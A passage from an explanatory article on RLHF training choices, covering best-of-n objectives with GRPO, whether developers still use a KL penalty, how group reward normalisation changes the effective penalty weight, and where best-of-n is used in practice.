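−∫ from r(y) to r_max of N·C(r)ᴺ⁻¹ dr,

where C(r) is the share of the current policy's responses that score at most r. This measures how much the expected reward after selection would change if y became slightly more likely. They estimate C from the group of responses that GRPO already samples, so the algorithm needs no other change and no separate calibration.

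An idealised version of the algorithm provably converges exponentially fast to the best policy for best-of-n objectives with a KL penalty. The proof treats the policy as a probability distribution that the algorithm can adjust freely, so it doesn't guarantee the same convergence for a neural network.

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, with eight responses per group and the same target KL divergence for every method. The new method achieved better combinations of the two rewards than standard training when users selected the best of four responses, but not when the model generated only one. Training a model for best-of-n is therefore a good choice only if the provider will use best-of-n, which requires compute both for training and for generating n responses per query.

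### Whether developers still use the KL penalty

Lambert writes in a September 2026 textbook that most RLHF implementations still penalise KL divergence from a reference policy. But many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Skywork OR-1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, all from 2025. Their training runs were longer than earlier RLHF runs, the rewards were harder to exploit, and removing the penalty let the models explore further from their starting point. The list may be incomplete, because technical reports don't always mention every technique.

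Recipes from 2026 vary in the same way. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, uses GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.1 and a frozen reference model. Its developers give the traditional reasons for the penalty, which are to preserve the model's existing abilities and prevent overoptimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for advanced science and maths problems, uses GRPO without a penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of its developers' two H100 GPUs.

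Some recipes use a KL penalty that doesn't limit total drift from the starting model, so training with it doesn't aim at the tilted policy. The penalty in the original PPO paper is one example. Another comes from controlled experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), where the GRPO baseline penalised divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch of responses. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its error rose during training.

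The published KL weight can also differ from β in the RLHF objective. GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. With a pass/fail reward and a weight of 0.04, the effective β is 0.02 when half the responses pass and about 0.006 when 2% pass. So even when a recipe keeps the KL penalty, the target tilt may differ between prompts.

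### Where developers use best-of-n

One common use of best-of-n is generating training data. Developers draw many responses to each training prompt, keep those that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on them. This is also called rejection sampling, though it differs from the exact sampler described earlier. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference training. Examples include WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of at most 1.4 nats and best-of-30 at most 2.4, so the target of one round of fine-tuning is a fairly small change to the model.

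This approach generates n responses per prompt only during training. Excluding fine-tuning, it uses less compute than best-of-n at inference once the model has answered about as many queries as there were training prompts. But the fine-tuned model may perform much worse than best-of-n, as in the distillation experiments described earlier. Lambert notes that nobody has published a standard implementation or explained why the method works as well as it does in practice.

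The "Pro" tiers of chat products use methods related to best-of-n, spending extra compute on each query. For reasoning models, the simplest version is majority voting, which samples several answers and returns the most common one. DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4 both used it. Selecting an answer with a trained scoring model is closer to best-of-n. According to Lambert, Anthropic mentioned this technique when it announced Claude 4, but it had not become common in openly documented reasoning recipes by 2026.

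In all these cases, developers combine best-of-n with training, either to produce data for the next training round or to select among the responses of a model they have already trained. The usual comparison, between best-of-n on the reference policy and a single response from a trained policy, therefore matches few decisions about a finished product. It is more relevant to someone who can't retrain a model, needs to change the reward often, or has too few queries to justify training.

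### What the benchmark means without a KL penalty

For rewards learned from human preferences, most training still aims at the tilted policy. For pass/fail rewards, the usual penalty weights are too small to limit accuracy much. If the reference policy is correct 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the tilted policy is correct 99.96% of the time. The tilted policy is then almost the same as the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which is exactly what rewind-and-repeat produces when it samples until the checker accepts an answer.

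If β is zero, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however far it has moved from the reference policy, so there is no unique optimum to use as a benchmark. The reference policy restricted to correct answers is still a natural comparison point, because it has the lowest KL divergence from the reference of any policy that is always correct.

Training without a penalty may end up fairly close to that policy anyway. Lambert describes further results from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closer to the starting model. They attribute this to training on the model's own samples, which keeps each update near what the model already does. This is only a tendency, and a long training run can still drift far from the starting model. Developers can detect such drift by measuring KL divergence,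 but the measurement can't establish whether choosing to allow it was a mistake.
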